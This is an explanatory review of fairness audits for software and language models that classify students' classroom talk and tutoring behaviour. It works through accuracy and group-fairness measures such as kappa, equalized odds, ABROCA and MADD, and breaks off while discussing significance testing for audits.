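# Algorithmic fairness in education: auditing automated classification of student talk and behaviour

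## How student talk and behaviour are classified, and what could be unfair about it

Algorithmic fairness in education is the study of whether software that scores, predicts or classifies students works worse for some groups of them than for others. Most research in the field deals with predictions, such as who will fail a course, and with automatic essay grading. A smaller part deals with software that sorts what students say and do into categories such as "off-task", "reasoning", "bored" or "gaming the system" (getting right answers out of a learning program without doing the learning). People used to do all this sorting by hand. A trained coder read a transcript or sat in a classroom, compared each remark or action with a coding scheme (a list of categories with definitions), and recorded the category that fitted. The work is slow and expensive. In the 2000s researchers began to train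 classifiers on hand-labelled examples, and after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 they began to ask general language models to do the coding directly.

All of these methods produce mistakes. The mistakes raise a question of fairness when they are more frequent for one group of students than for another, or tend in a different direction. This is called differential error, and the usual way to look for it is a subgroup audit, which computes the errors separately for each group and compares them.

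### From a remark to a dashboard

*Using Transformers to Provide Teachers with Personalized Feedback on their Classroom Discourse* (Suresh, Jacobs and colleagues, 2021) describes TalkMoves, an application that records mathematics teachers' lessons, transcribes them and classifies what the teacher says. The teacher starts a recording on an iPad that swivels to follow her, wears one audio marker and leaves four more around the room. The recording goes to a server, where Amazon's speech recogniser turns it into text. A classifier then takes each teacher sentence, together with the student sentence just before it, and gives a probability to each of six talk moves and to "none". A talk move is a kind of classroom talk with a teaching or learning function, such as pressing a student for reasons.

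Only the teacher's sentence gets a label, but the label depends on what the student said. If a student says "add two here" and the teacher repeats those words, the move is "restating". If she answers "Julia told us she would add two here", it is "revoicing", because she has added to what she heard. Software then totals the labels for the lesson, and a dashboard shows the teacher how often she used each move, the share of talk that came from students and the number of one-word student answers. Twenty-one teachers used the first version during the 2019–2020 school year.

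The teacher's dashboard shows totals rather than single remarks, so the teacher can't see the individual errors. Suresh and colleagues found that the speech recogniser severely underestimated how much students talked, probably because children's speech is harder to recognise. The students' share of talk would therefore come out too low however good the classifier was.

Typed chat doesn't need to be recorded or transcribed, and learning software logs each answer, hint request and pause instead of words. The remaining steps are the same as for speech. Someone divides the record into units (either turns, each a stretch of speech or a single message, or short clips of actions), a person or a program labels each unit, and the totals are then used for some purpose. In *Evaluating Gaming Detector Model Robustness Over Time*, Levin, Baker and colleagues list three uses for labels of gaming the system: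 judging the quality of teaching material, studying the long-term effects of disengagement, and intervening automatically while the student is still working.

### Detectors trained on labelled data

A detector is a classifier fitted to examples with known labels. For TalkMoves, the examples were 501 written transcripts of mathematics lessons, about 177,000 sentences, which two experienced annotators had coded by hand. Their codes served as the reference labels, against which a system is scored. Many papers call these labels "ground truth", which overstates how reliable a trained person's judgement can be.

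Behaviour detectors start from a program's logs. Levin and colleagues cut the logs of MATHia, a mathematics tutoring program formerly called Cognitive Tutor, into clips of at least 20 seconds and at least eight actions, and two coders read the clips as text. They counted a clip as gaming if the student asked for hint after hint until the program gave the answer, or typed in guesses quickly and systematically, for instance "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8". The researchers then described every clip with 153 numbers, such as time per action, errors on the step so far and hints requested, and a learning algorithm searched for combinations that separate the gaming clips from the rest. Some gaming detectors instead use rules written by experts, but these also depend on people for their reference labels, according to *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling* (2025).

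Boredom is harder to identify from a log, so developers send observers into classrooms. *Inconsistencies in the Definition and Annotation of Student Engagement in Virtual Learning* (2022) describes a widely used protocol called BROMP, in which a certified observer watches a student with side glances and judges the student's state from face, posture, speech and work on the computer. According to *Towards an Understanding of Affect*, the developers of the boredom detector for ASSISTments, an online mathematics platform, collected 3,075 field observations and matched them to the logs. The finished detector needs only the logs, so it can classify a student as bored when nobody has observed her, based on how observers judged other students. Emotion words may also differ subtly in meaning between cultures, as *Says Who* notes.

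### Language models as annotators

A language-model annotator is a general model that applies a coding scheme from a prompt, without training on labelled data for the task. *Automated Coding of Communication Data Using ChatGPT* (2025) describes the job as inferring abstract criteria from written instructions and a small set of examples. In *Automated Coding of Communications in Collaborative Problem-solving Tasks Using ChatGPT*, Hao, Cui and colleagues (2024) built prompts from the goal, the coding scheme, about ten expert-made examples per category, and the input and output format, followed by the chat itself. The chats were typed by people solving problems together, with about 1,500 turns from each of five tasks. The participants were paid crowd workers, so applying the results to schoolchildren requires some caution.

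One of the two schemes had four categories: sharing ideas, negotiating ideas, regulating problem solving and maintaining communication. The human coders put "wanna just go with c" under regulating. They put "Yeah", typed in reply to a partner's idea, under maintaining communication, although the scheme gives agreement as an example of negotiating. Another careful coder could have chosen differently, and a model that did so would have been marked wrong.

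For an auditor, the important difference between the two methods is that training a detector requires labelled examples, which can later serve as a test. A language model can be prompted without any, so a school or researcher can use one to code a million turns and have nothing to check the results against.

### Measuring accuracy

Take 1,000 utterances, 200 of them truly off-task according to the reference labels. A classifier flags 240, and 160 of its flags are right.

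| | Truly off-task | Not off-task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 720 | 760 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of utterances that actually belong to the category, is 0.20. The true-positive rate, also called recall, is 160 out of 200, or 0.80. The false-positive rate is 80 out of the 800 utterances outside the category, or 0.10. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 160 out of 240, or 0.67. Some researchers combine precision and recall into their harmonic mean, F1, which is 0.73 here.

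The classifier and the reference agree on 880 utterances, or 88%, but a program that never flagged anything would agree with the reference on 800. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. Two coders who labelled at random, but with the same totals as in the table, would agree on 0.20 × 0.24 + 0.80 × 0.76 = 0.656 of the utterances. Kappa is the agreement above this level divided by the maximum possible agreement above it. Here it is (0.88 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656) = 0.65. The program that never flags anything has a kappa of zero.

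Most classifiers produce a score, and somebody chooses the threshold above which a score becomes a flag. Lowering the threshold flags more real cases but also more non-cases. The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random real case gets a higher score than a random non-case. Bosch, D'Mello and colleagues note in *Detecting Student Emotions in Computer-Enabled Classrooms* that an AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance level.

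A detector can have a high AUC and a low kappa. Pinto and Paquette (2025), in *A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors*, review past work on gaming detection for a set of 10,397 clips from 59 students, with 6.8% of the clips labelled as gaming. One model reached an AUC of 0.876 and a kappa of 0.376. The low base rate is part of the reason. If only 50 of the 1,000 utterances above were off-task, and the true-positive and false-positive rates stayed at 0.80 and 0.10, the classifier would find 40 of them and wrongly flag 95 others. Precision would drop to 0.30 and kappa to 0.39. Base rates do vary this much in practice. *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (2026) gives gaming rates of 3–10% in many past studies and 20–40% in tutoring systems with scaffolded, hint-based designs.

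How high a kappa should be depends on how well people agree on the same material, the human–human baseline. BROMP certifies observers who reach 0.6, and the coders who labelled gaming for Levin and colleagues reached 0.62. In the study by Hao and colleagues, two human coders agreed at 0.683 on a group decision task, and GPT-4o agreed with the expert coder at 0.694. On a science task about condensation, coded with the four-category scheme, the human coders reached 0.779 and the model 0.576. Hao and colleagues suspect that the model did worse because of the scheme, which its designers had drawn mainly from theory. Whether the same model looked as good as a person therefore depended on the scheme and task.

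Human annotators of the TalkMoves transcripts agreed above 0.90, which sets a higher standard for automated classification of talk moves. In *How well do Large Language Models Recognize Instructional Moves*, Vanacore and Kizilcec (2025) used some of those transcripts to test six language models that were leading in December 2025. Kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.58. The best result came from a prompt that included every example in the human coders' manual. Its recall was 0.75 and its precision 0.56, so nearly half the moves the model identified were false positives. Its F1 was 0.61, compared with 0.793 for the best trained classifier of Suresh and colleagues, though the two tests used different samples. Newer models may well do better. The models did worst on moves that depend on the social situation, such as revoicing, and better on explicit ones, such as restating.

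All these figures depend on the people and setting that produced the test data, as well as on the classifier. *Automated Feedback to Peer Tutors Increases Their Talk Moves and Learner Reasoning* (2026) notes that the accuracy of classroom talk measures depends on how closely a setting resembles the training material. Levin and colleagues trained gaming detectors on logs from 2005 and tested them on logs from 2021. A simple decision tree held up, with an AUC of 0.716. A random forest, which had scored 0.784 on unseen students from 2005, fell to 0.509, and a third algorithm, XGBoost, fell to 0.333, which is worse than guessing.

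### What an uneven error could do

The table doesn't show who spoke the utterances. Suppose 150 of the 200 off-task utterances came from a majority group and 50 from a minority group. The classifier could find 135 of the majority group's and 25 of the minority group's. Its true-positive rate would then be 0.90 for the majority group and 0.50 for the minority group, but the overall rate would still be 0.80.

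The consequences depend on what the label is for. If a flag brings help, the group with the lower true-positive rate gets less of it. Kizilcec and Lee (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Education*, work through a case in which dropout-warning software overlooks struggling women more often than struggling men. They also consider false warnings about capable students, which may lead teachers to expect less of those students and may in turn lower their results. If a flag brings a reprimand, false positives are the harmful error, because a student can be punished on the basis of a wrong label. A school may also adopt a tool for one purpose and then use it for the other. Baker and Hawn, in *Algorithmic Bias in Education*, give the example of a model meant to help teachers notice disengagement that a school then uses for participation grades.

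A biased classifier can do harm even when no one uses it to make decisions about students. If it fails to recognise reasoning in one group's way of speaking, that group will look less thoughtful on any dashboard that shows its results. Biased classifiers can also produce false research findings. If a detector over-reports boredom among rural students, a study that relies on it will find a boredom gap between rural and urban students, and a larger sample will only make that false finding look more certain.

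### Where bias can enter

Kizilcec and Lee divide building and using such a system into three stages: measurement, model learning and action. Their running example is college admissions, but the stages also apply well to labelling student talk and behaviour.

At the measurement stage, people decide what to record, whom to record and what the target label is. A sample with few members of a group tends to produce a worse classifier for that group. Biased reference labels are a bigger problem because they also make the audit unreliable. Baker and Hawn imagine records of school violence in which staff write up the same act more often when the student is Black. A classifier that reproduced those records would score well for every group when audited against them, despite the bias.

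Model learning turns the data into a classifier. Kizilcec and Lee warn that overall accuracy can hide poor results for students who are scarce in the data, and they find no type of model that is generally fairer than the rest. Removing race or gender from the inputs offers little protection, since a combination of other inputs can act as a proxy for it. When the annotator is a language model, the company that built it has already trained it on vast amounts of web text, and the researcher who writes the prompt has no influence over that training.

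The action stage begins when somebody reads the output. Kizilcec and Lee describe an admissions officer who distrusts the software and questions its predictions only when they contradict her stereotypes. A teacher could easily treat off-task flags the same way, believing the ones about students she already thinks lazy, even if the classifier were accurate. Kizilcec and Lee also set out formal definitions of a fair classifier, which mainly concern the model's predictions and largely leave out the other two stages.

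### Which groups researchers have studied

Baker and Hawn reviewed the evidence on algorithmic bias in education up to the early 2020s. Most studies compared students by race or ethnicity, gender or nationality. One or a few studies each looked at native language, disability, parents' education, family income, military family background, and urban versus rural location. Indigenous students appeared as a separate group in only one study, which had 44 of them among more than 14,000 students, too few for stable results. Baker and Hawn found no education studies of bias by dialect, a serious gap for software that analyses speech, and none on non-binary or transgender students.

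In an update for the OECD, Baker, Hawn and Lee counted six more studies of race in the United States and three more of gender. Algorithms were typically less effective for Black and Hispanic students, while the gender effects favoured male students in some cases and female students in others. Many of the newer studies found smaller effects than the older ones, perhaps because researchers had previously left small effects unpublished or had since begun to study a wider range of settings. Three of four studies on native language found bias against non-native speakers. Researchers had still not examined religion, age, the children of migrant workers, sexual orientation or any specific disability except speech impairment, and the great majority of the work came from the United States.

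Very little of this evidence concerns labels for talk or behaviour. Most of the studies that Baker and Hawn tabulate deal with dropout, grades, test scores and essay marking. Two are closer to this subject, and both compare urban students with others. Detectors of emotions such as boredom and confusion generally worked better on the kind of population they were trained on. Detectors that classified questions asked in class performed no worse when transferred between urban and non-urban schools.

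An audit also needs demographic data about the students. Baker and colleagues report that researchers in the United States commonly need parental consent if they collect this data, but no consent if they don't. Many therefore leave it out, and it is difficult to collect afterwards.

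## Definitions of a fair classifier, and why they conflict

An auditor who has a classifier's labels, the reference labels and the students' demographic data still has to decide which figures should match across groups. Kizilcec and Lee sort definitions of fairness into three families. Statistical definitions compare rates between groups. Similarity-based definitions compare students who are similar in the ways that matter for the task. Causal definitions compare the label a student received with the one they would have received as a member of another group. Most audits in education use statistical definitions, which need only the labels and group memberships.

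### Equal flags, equal errors or equal precision

Let D = 1 mean that the classifier flags an utterance as off-task, and Y = 1 that the utterance really is off-task according to the reference labels. A and B are two groups of students. The simplest statistical definition requires equal flagging rates, which researchers also call demographic parity or independence:

P(D = 1 | A) = P(D = 1 | B)

If the classifier labels 24% of the boys' utterances off-task, it should label 24% of the girls' utterances off-task. Two samples rarely match exactly, so *FairAIED* (2024), a survey of fairness in educational AI, states the rule as a difference in rates below a small threshold. The formula doesn't use reference labels, so this is the one statistical definition that an auditor can check without them.

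Because this definition leaves out Y, a program that flagged 24% of each group's utterances at random would satisfy it, and an accurate classifier would fail it whenever the groups' true rates differ. *Evaluating the Fairness of Predictive Student Models Through Slicing Analysis* (Gardner, Brooks and Baker, 2019) gives the example of online data science courses in which women drop out more often than men. A model that flagged women and men at equal rates couldn't predict the higher dropout among women, so it couldn't be used to give them the help they need.

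Another definition requires equal error rates, also known as equalized odds or separation:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, B)

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, B)

The upper line requires equal true-positive rates across groups, and the lower line requires equal false-positive rates. An off-task remark is then equally likely to be caught whichever group the speaker belongs to, and students who are working run the same risk of a wrong flag in every group. This is the most direct test for differential error, but it depends entirely on the reference labels and applies only at the threshold where the auditor computed the rates.

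Equal precision, which also goes by the names predictive parity and sufficiency, turns the condition around:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, B)

Equal precision means that a flag is equally likely to be right whichever group the student belongs to. This is useful to a teacher who sees only the flags. But it is easy to satisfy in an absurd way. Kizilcec and Lee suppose that 25% of male students and 50% of female students will drop out. Software that flags every man has a precision of 25% for men. If it also flags just a few women, and a quarter of those will drop out, its precision is the same for both groups, but nearly all the women who need help get none.

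### The conflict over base rates

The classifier from the earlier example found 80% of the off-task utterances in a group of 1,000, here called group A, and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. A second group, B, is the same size but has half as many off-task utterances. The classifier makes errors at the same rates in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly off-task | 200 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 160 | 80 |
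| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 90 |
| True-positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False-positive rate | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Flagging rate | 24% | 17% |
| Precision | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Agreement with the reference | 88% | 89% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.65 | 0.53 |

The classifier has equal error rates, but its flagging rates and precision are unequal. To see why, let π be a group's base rate and TPR and FPR its true-positive and false-positive rates. Off-task utterances with a flag make up a share TPR·π of everything the group says, and on-task utterances with a flag make up a share FPR·(1−π). It follows that

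precision = TPR·π / (TPR·π + FPR·(1−π))

For group A this gives 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08) = 0.67, and for group B 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09) = 0.47. Group B's figure is lower because the group has fewer off-task remarks to find and more on-task remarks to flag by mistake.

Suppose the developer wants a precision of 0.67 in group B as well. If the false-positive rate stays at 0.10, there will be 90 wrong flags, and reaching that precision would take 180 correct ones, but group B has only 100 off-task utterances. If the true-positive rate stays at 0.80, the false-positive rate must fall to 0.044. A student in group A who is working would then be more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in group B. Equal flagging rates don't solve the problem either. Even if the classifier flagged 240 utterances in group B and caught all 100 off-task ones, 140 flags would be wrong and precision would be 0.42.

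Baker and Hawn summarise the proofs that this conflict is general. Kleinberg and colleagues showed in 2017 that a classifier's scores can't satisfy three conditions together: calibration (of the cases with a score of 0.7, 70% are real, in every group), equal average scores for the real cases of each group, and equal average scores for the non-cases. The only exceptions are perfect prediction and equal base rates. Chouldechova reached a similar result the same year with data from COMPAS, software that estimates whether defendants in the United States will reoffend. In education, researchers have found the same trade-off in the automatic scoring of English proficiency tests and in predicting grades in required college courses. An audit's verdict can therefore depend on the measure. In *Evaluation of group fairness measures in student performance prediction problems*, Le Quy, Nguyen and colleagues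 (2022) compared such measures on several educational datasets and found that the choice of measure and the choice of grade threshold both mattered.

The conflict is more serious when the base rates are further apart. If group B had 190 off-task utterances instead of 100, its precision would be 0.65, and few people would care about the difference between the groups.

### Why kappa differs when error rates don't

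Studies of automated coding usually report kappa, which also depends on the base rate, as the earlier example with only 50 off-task utterances showed. In the table the classifier agrees with the reference slightly more often in group B, yet its kappa there is lower. So few of group B's utterances are off-task or flagged that chance agreement is already 76.4%. The classifier's 89% is 12.6 points above that, out of a possible 23.6, which gives 0.53. If q is the flagging rate, the general formula is

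kappa = 2π(1−π)(TPR − FPR) / [π(1−q) + q(1−π)]

With the true-positive rate fixed at 0.80 and the false-positive rate at 0.10, kappa and precision change with the base rate as follows.

| Base rate | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Kappa | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

An auditor who saw only the kappas, 0.65 for group A and 0.53 for group B, might well report that the classifier is biased against group B, although a remark of either kind has the same chance of a wrong label in both groups. Equal kappas can also mislead. With the same true-positive rate, group B would reach 0.65 only if the classifier wrongly flagged about 5.7% of that group's on-task utterances, compared with 10% in group A.

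The lower kappa reflects less reliable flags in group B, as the group's precision also shows, but it isn't evidence that error rates differ between groups. An audit therefore needs to report each group's true-positive and false-positive rates beside kappa. Two human coders with constant error rates will also have a lower kappa on a group that is rarely off-task, so an auditor should compute the human–human baseline separately for each group.

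### When unequal error rates have an innocent explanation

Some critics doubt that error rates should be equal across groups, even when the groups have equal base rates. Kizilcec and Lee report Corbett-Davies and Goel's argument that error rates can differ simply because the underlying risks are spread differently in the two groups.

Suppose that two groups each have 200 off-task utterances in 1,000 and that the classifier's scores are accurate probabilities. In the first group the evidence is clear, with 200 utterances scoring 0.9 and the other 800 scoring 0.025. In the second it is less clear, with 200 scoring 0.6 and 800 scoring 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags 200 utterances in each group. It finds 180 of the off-task utterances in the first group and 120 in the second, so the true-positive rates are 0.90 and 0.60. The scores have the same meaning for both groups and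 the threshold is the same, so a defender can say that the classifier treats equal evidence equally. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues more broadly that a model that does as well as possible for every subgroup will not generally do equally well for all of them, because their data differ.

This defence is stronger for predictions than for labels. No amount of data can show for certain in October who will drop out in May. But a remark is already either off-task or not when the classifier labels it, and a human coder can usually tell which. If the classifier's output is less certain for one group's remarks, the likely causes are the recording, the transcript or the training data, all of which a developer can improve.

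A developer who must use an existing classifier can usually equalise the error rates only by setting a different threshold for each group. An utterance with a score of 0.55 might then be flagged if a girl said it but not if a boy did. Gardner and colleagues note that people commonly reject such treatment as discriminatory, and it also violates the similarity-based definitions. Separate thresholds can still work well technically. Yao, Cortez and Yu (2025), in *Towards Fair and Privacy-Aware Transfer Learning for Educational Predictive Modeling*, studied software that predicts whether first-year students will return to their community college the next fall. When a college used a model from elsewhere, thresholds based on each group's past outcomes improved accuracy and fairness more than established methods for adapting the model did.

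### Comparing whole curves with ABROCA

Equalized odds concerns one threshold, but the developer of a detector often doesn't know which threshold a school will choose. An expensive intervention calls for a strict one and a gentle reminder for a lax one. Gardner and colleagues therefore wanted to compare groups across all thresholds. They didn't want to do it by subtracting one group's AUC from the other's, because the ROC curves may cross. A classifier can be better for one group at strict thresholds and for the other at lax ones, and the two differences then cancel out. Their alternative is the Absolute Between-ROC Area, or ABROCA:

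ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |ROC_A(f) − ROC_B(f)| df

ROC_A(f) is the true-positive rate in group A when its false-positive rate is f. The vertical bars take the absolute value of each gap, so the integral is the area between the two curves.

Suppose a classifier scores utterances for off-task talk in urban and rural schools. Among urban students, half of the off-task utterances score higher than everything else, and the other half score no differently from on-task talk. Among rural students, half of the on-task utterances score lower than everything else, and the other half score no differently from off-task talk. The AUC is 0.75 in both groups. At a false-positive rate of 0.10, however, the classifier finds 55% of urban students' off-task utterances and 20% of rural students'. At a false-positive rate of 0.50, it finds 75% and 100%. The two ROC curves cross, and the area between them is 0.083 on each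 side of the crossing point. These areas cancel in the difference in AUC but add up to an ABROCA of 0.17.

That is large by the standards of real models. Gardner and colleagues applied five models that predict dropout to 44 massive open online courses, inferring students' gender from their names. The average ABROCA between men and women ranged from 0.018 to 0.035. They put the practical range of the measure at 0.5 to 1, which must be a mistake, since two curves that both beat guessing can't enclose an area larger than 0.5. In one business course, the curves for men and women crossed at four points, so an auditor who checked equalized odds at one of them would have found no disparity.

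ABROCA works best for comparing candidate models before anyone has decided how to use them. It has no sign, so it doesn't show which group is worse off. It also gives weight to thresholds that no school would use, although Gardner and colleagues point out that an auditor can restrict the integral to a relevant range. A poor model can have a low ABROCA. The lowest average in Gardner and colleagues' study belonged to a model with an AUC of 0.558, and they acknowledge that a developer could reduce ABROCA to zero by randomising the predictions. *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (Borchers and Baker, 2025) shows that chance alone can only raise ABROCA, which makes values from small samples hard to interpret.

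A more serious gap is that ABROCA does not detect a shift in one group's scores that preserves their order. Suppose a classifier scores every rural utterance 0.2 lower than it would score the same utterance from an urban student. The order of the rural utterances stays the same, so the two ROC curves are identical and ABROCA is zero. But schools use one threshold for everybody. At 0.5, an off-task remark that would have scored 0.6 now scores 0.4 and is not flagged, so the classifier misses more off-task talk among rural students. An ABROCA of zero therefore means only that both groups could have the same error rates, possibly with a separate threshold for each.

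Yao, Tang and colleagues (2025) still use AUC in *When the Past Misleads*, measuring fairness by the AUC gap, the largest difference in AUC between any two groups. This measure is easy to apply to many groups, including combinations such as Black women, whereas ABROCA needs a series of pairwise comparisons. In the example of the crossing curves, however, the AUC gap would be zero.

### Comparing scores with MADD

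Verger, Lallé and colleagues, in *Is Your Model “MADD”?*, object that all these measures are about accuracy. Two classifiers can be equally accurate and still treat groups very differently, and equal numbers of errors can do more harm to one group than to another. Their Model Absolute Density Distance, or MADD, leaves the true labels out and compares the scores themselves. The auditor rounds every score, for instance to the nearest 0.01, and works out what share of each group has each value. With d_A(k) as the share of group A with the rounded score k,

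MADD = Σ |d_A(k) − d_B(k)|

where the sum covers all possible values of k. The result is 0 if the scores of both groups have the same distribution and 2 if the groups have no value in common.

Verger and colleagues tested MADD on models that predict who will pass a course, using records from the Open University, a British distance-learning institution. In one social science course, a logistic regression had an ABROCA of 0.03 between students from poorer and richer areas, but a MADD of 1.85. A decision tree had the same ABROCA and a MADD of 0.85. On average, the logistic regression gave students from richer areas lower predicted chances of passing. Poverty was among its inputs, so it could shift a whole group's scores without changing the order within the group. An auditor using only ABROCA would have missed this shift.

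MADD is useful for detecting different treatment when nobody has reliable labels. As Borchers and Baker note, it belongs with equal flagging rates, and like them it can penalise accurate predictions when the groups' true rates differ. If the classifier in the table gave every utterance a score of either 0 or 1, its MADD would be |0.24 − 0.17| + |0.76 − 0.83| = 0.14. A perfect classifier would flag 20% of group A and 10% of group B, so its MADD would be 0.20. By this measure, the classifier that makes no mistakes is less fair than the one that makes 230. MADD also ignores the distance between scores. If everyone in one group scored 0.70 and everyone in the other 0.71, MADD would take its maximum value of 2, although only a threshold between those two scores would separate the groups. Verger and colleagues recommend MADD only for models that already predict well, as a complement to measures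 of accuracy.

### Predicting the errors with pseudo-R²

ABROCA and MADD both compare two groups at a time, and both need a score for each utterance, which a language-model annotator often doesn't provide. In *Contexts Matter but How?*, Xu, Olson and colleagues (2024) used a measure that isn't limited to two groups. According to Borchers and Baker, it tests how well students' demographic attributes predict whether each of the classifier's predictions is correct. If gender, race and home language together explain none of the variation in correctness, the classifier is equally accurate for everyone. The usual measure of how much they explain is a pseudo-R², which is zero when the attributes are no help and rises as they become more informative. One common version, McFadden's, is 1 minus the ratio of the log-likelihood of the model with the attributes to that of a model without them.

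This is most useful when an auditor wants to examine several attributes at once, but it treats all errors alike. For the two groups in the table, McFadden's version comes to about 0.0003, since the classifier is right 88% of the time in one group and 89% in the other. Suppose instead that two groups each have 200 off-task utterances in 1,000. In the first, the classifier misses 120 off-task utterances and flags no on-task ones. In the second, it finds all the off-task utterances but also flags 120 on-task ones. It is right 88% of the time in both, so the pseudo-R² is exactly zero, even though the classifier misses most of the off-task talk in the first group and makes all its false accusations in the second.

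### Comparing individuals

Similarity-based definitions compare individual students rather than groups. The best known, individual fairness (Dwork and colleagues, 2012), requires that similar individuals receive similar decisions. For off-task labels, two students who make equivalent remarks at the same point in a lesson would get the same label, which would protect a student whom the group averages overlook. But as Kizilcec and Lee explain, experts first have to define a measure of similarity, which can itself be unfair. The experts must decide, for example, whether "this is so dumb" is equivalent to "I don't see the point of this exercise". If they decide that it isn't, students who speak bluntly will get more off-task labels, and the classifier will still satisfy the definition.

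A weaker version, fairness through unawareness, leaves group membership out of the inputs. Other inputs can still stand in for group membership, and leaving it out sometimes does harm. Kleinberg and colleagues found in 2018 that a model of college success became more accurate when it included race, and that it predicted success for a larger share of Black applicants. Kizilcec and Lee review other studies of student data, in which adding demographic data improved accuracy in one case and made no difference in another.

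Counterfactual fairness, the main causal definition, requires that a student's label would have been the same had the student belonged to a different group. This comes closest to what people usually mean by discrimination, but nobody can observe the same student in two groups, so the auditor needs a causal model of what would have changed. For talk, the hard part is deciding whether the words would change. Replacing only the name on a transcript will reveal a classifier that reacts to names, but not one that mistakes features of a dialect for off-task talk. To catch the second kind, the auditor has to rewrite the remark as the student would have said it in the other group, and the result depends on the quality of the rewriting. Verger and colleagues consider causal definitions impractical for most purposes because they require so much prior knowledge.

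### Matching the criterion to the use

Kizilcec and Lee argue that the choice of fairness definition depends on what happens after the classification, such as whether students are placed on academic probation or assigned a tutor. They prefer equal flagging rates where the consequences for the student are negative or the groups start out on an equal footing, and equal error rates or equal precision where the aim is to help those who need it.

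For an alert that leads to a reprimand, equal flagging rates are harder to defend than that advice suggests. To equalise them in the table, the classifier would have to flag 70 more utterances in group B, at least 50 of them wrongly. It is better to equalise the false-positive rate, because that is the risk of being flagged while doing nothing wrong. The teacher who receives the alerts also needs to know the precision for each group, since more than half of this classifier's flags in group B are wrong.

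The case for equal flagging rates is much stronger if the reference labels are in doubt. Friedler and colleagues, whose work Kizilcec and Lee describe, distinguish two beliefs about data. One is that the measurements reflect what students are really like. The other is that groups don't differ in any relevant way, so differences in the measurements come from outside causes. Someone who holds the second belief will attribute the difference between 200 and 100 off-task utterances to the coders, and will conclude that a classifier with equal error rates against those labels reproduces the coders' bias.

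Gardner and colleagues favour ABROCA partly because a prediction in their field isn't good or bad news in itself. A warning that a student may drop out only informs whatever support comes next. That is reasonable for a dropout model whose use is undecided, but a teacher is unlikely to read "off-task" as neutral.

For feedback to teachers about good talk, such as reasoning, the most important criterion is equal true-positive rates. A teacher who looks at the transcript may notice that the dashboard shows reasoning that wasn't there, but nothing on the dashboard prompts her to look for reasoning the classifier missed.

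Some critics also think people rely too much on formal criteria. Baker and Hawn recall that specialists in educational testing had proposed many similar definitions by the 1970s. In 1976, Petersen and Novick feared that the search for formal definitions would distract from more direct work on equity. Green and colleagues now similarly argue that a seemingly objective number lets decision-makers avoid asking whether to use an algorithm at all. Baker and Hawn put more hope in collecting better data than in adjusting models afterwards.

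For a research count, equal error rates are the most important condition. The flagging rate is π·(TPR − FPR) + FPR, so if two groups have the same error rates and are equally often off-task, the classifier will flag them equally often, apart from chance. If the groups are off-task at different rates, the difference in flagging rates can still be the wrong size. In the table, the true difference is 10 percentage points, but the difference in flagging rates is only 7.

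## Simulation studies: how much data an audit needs

The calculations so far have treated each group's error rates as known. In practice an auditor has only a sample of students, and the error rates measured in two groups will differ somewhat by chance even if the classifier works equally well for both. Simulations show how large these chance differences tend to be. A researcher simulates a population with a known gap between groups, often zero, draws a sample from it, computes the fairness measure as an auditor would, and repeats this hundreds of times. The simulated population may not resemble real students very closely, but its true gap is known, which is never the case with real data.

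### How large ABROCA gets by chance

Borchers and Baker used simulation to study ABROCA, the area between two groups' ROC curves. They drew scores for negative observations from a normal distribution with mean 0 and scores for positive observations from one with mean d, both with a standard deviation of 1. The AUC is then Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution, so an AUC of 0.8 requires a d of 1.19. Borchers and Baker pooled two such groups, fitted a logistic regression to a random 80% of the observations and computed ABROCA on the other 20%, the test set. They ran every setting 1,000 times, with total sample sizes from 500 to 100,000.

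In the first experiment, both groups had an AUC of 0.8 and the same underlying curve, so the true ABROCA was zero, but the median ABROCA was 0.08 with 100 test cases, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. With 100 test cases, even the lower end of the 95% range was 0.03. Gardner and colleagues found average ABROCAs of 0.018 to 0.035 between men and women in online courses. Those values would be unremarkable in a test set of 1,000 even if the true ABROCA were zero, though such courses may well have supplied more test cases.

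ABROCA is inflated in small test sets because its formula takes the absolute value of the gap between two groups' ROC curves. In a test set of 100, each group has about 25 positive cases, so its ROC curve rises in steps of 0.04. Two such curves almost never coincide, even if the groups come from the same population. Differences in AUC scatter around zero, but ABROCA counts every gap as positive, so chance differences between the curves can only increase it.

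This applies fully only when the groups don't differ. If one true curve lies well above the other, noise widens the gap in some places and narrows it in others, and in large samples ABROCA approaches the true difference in AUC. The distortion was worst when Borchers and Baker split both the groups and the outcomes 90 to 10. School datasets often have both imbalances, with a small minority of students and a rare behaviour.

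### The chance of detecting a real gap

A small sample can also hide a real gap. Borchers (2025), in *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, developed a significance test for ABROCA and measured its power, the probability of detecting a gap that exists. Standard tests assume a known distribution, and none that Borchers tried fitted ABROCA. Even the closest, the Weibull distribution, fitted poorly at the extremes, which a significance test depends on.

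Borchers therefore used a randomization test. The auditor keeps the scores and reference labels fixed, then repeatedly shuffles the group labels at random and recomputes ABROCA. The p-value is the share of shuffled values that exceed the original value. If the p-value is below 0.05, chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap.

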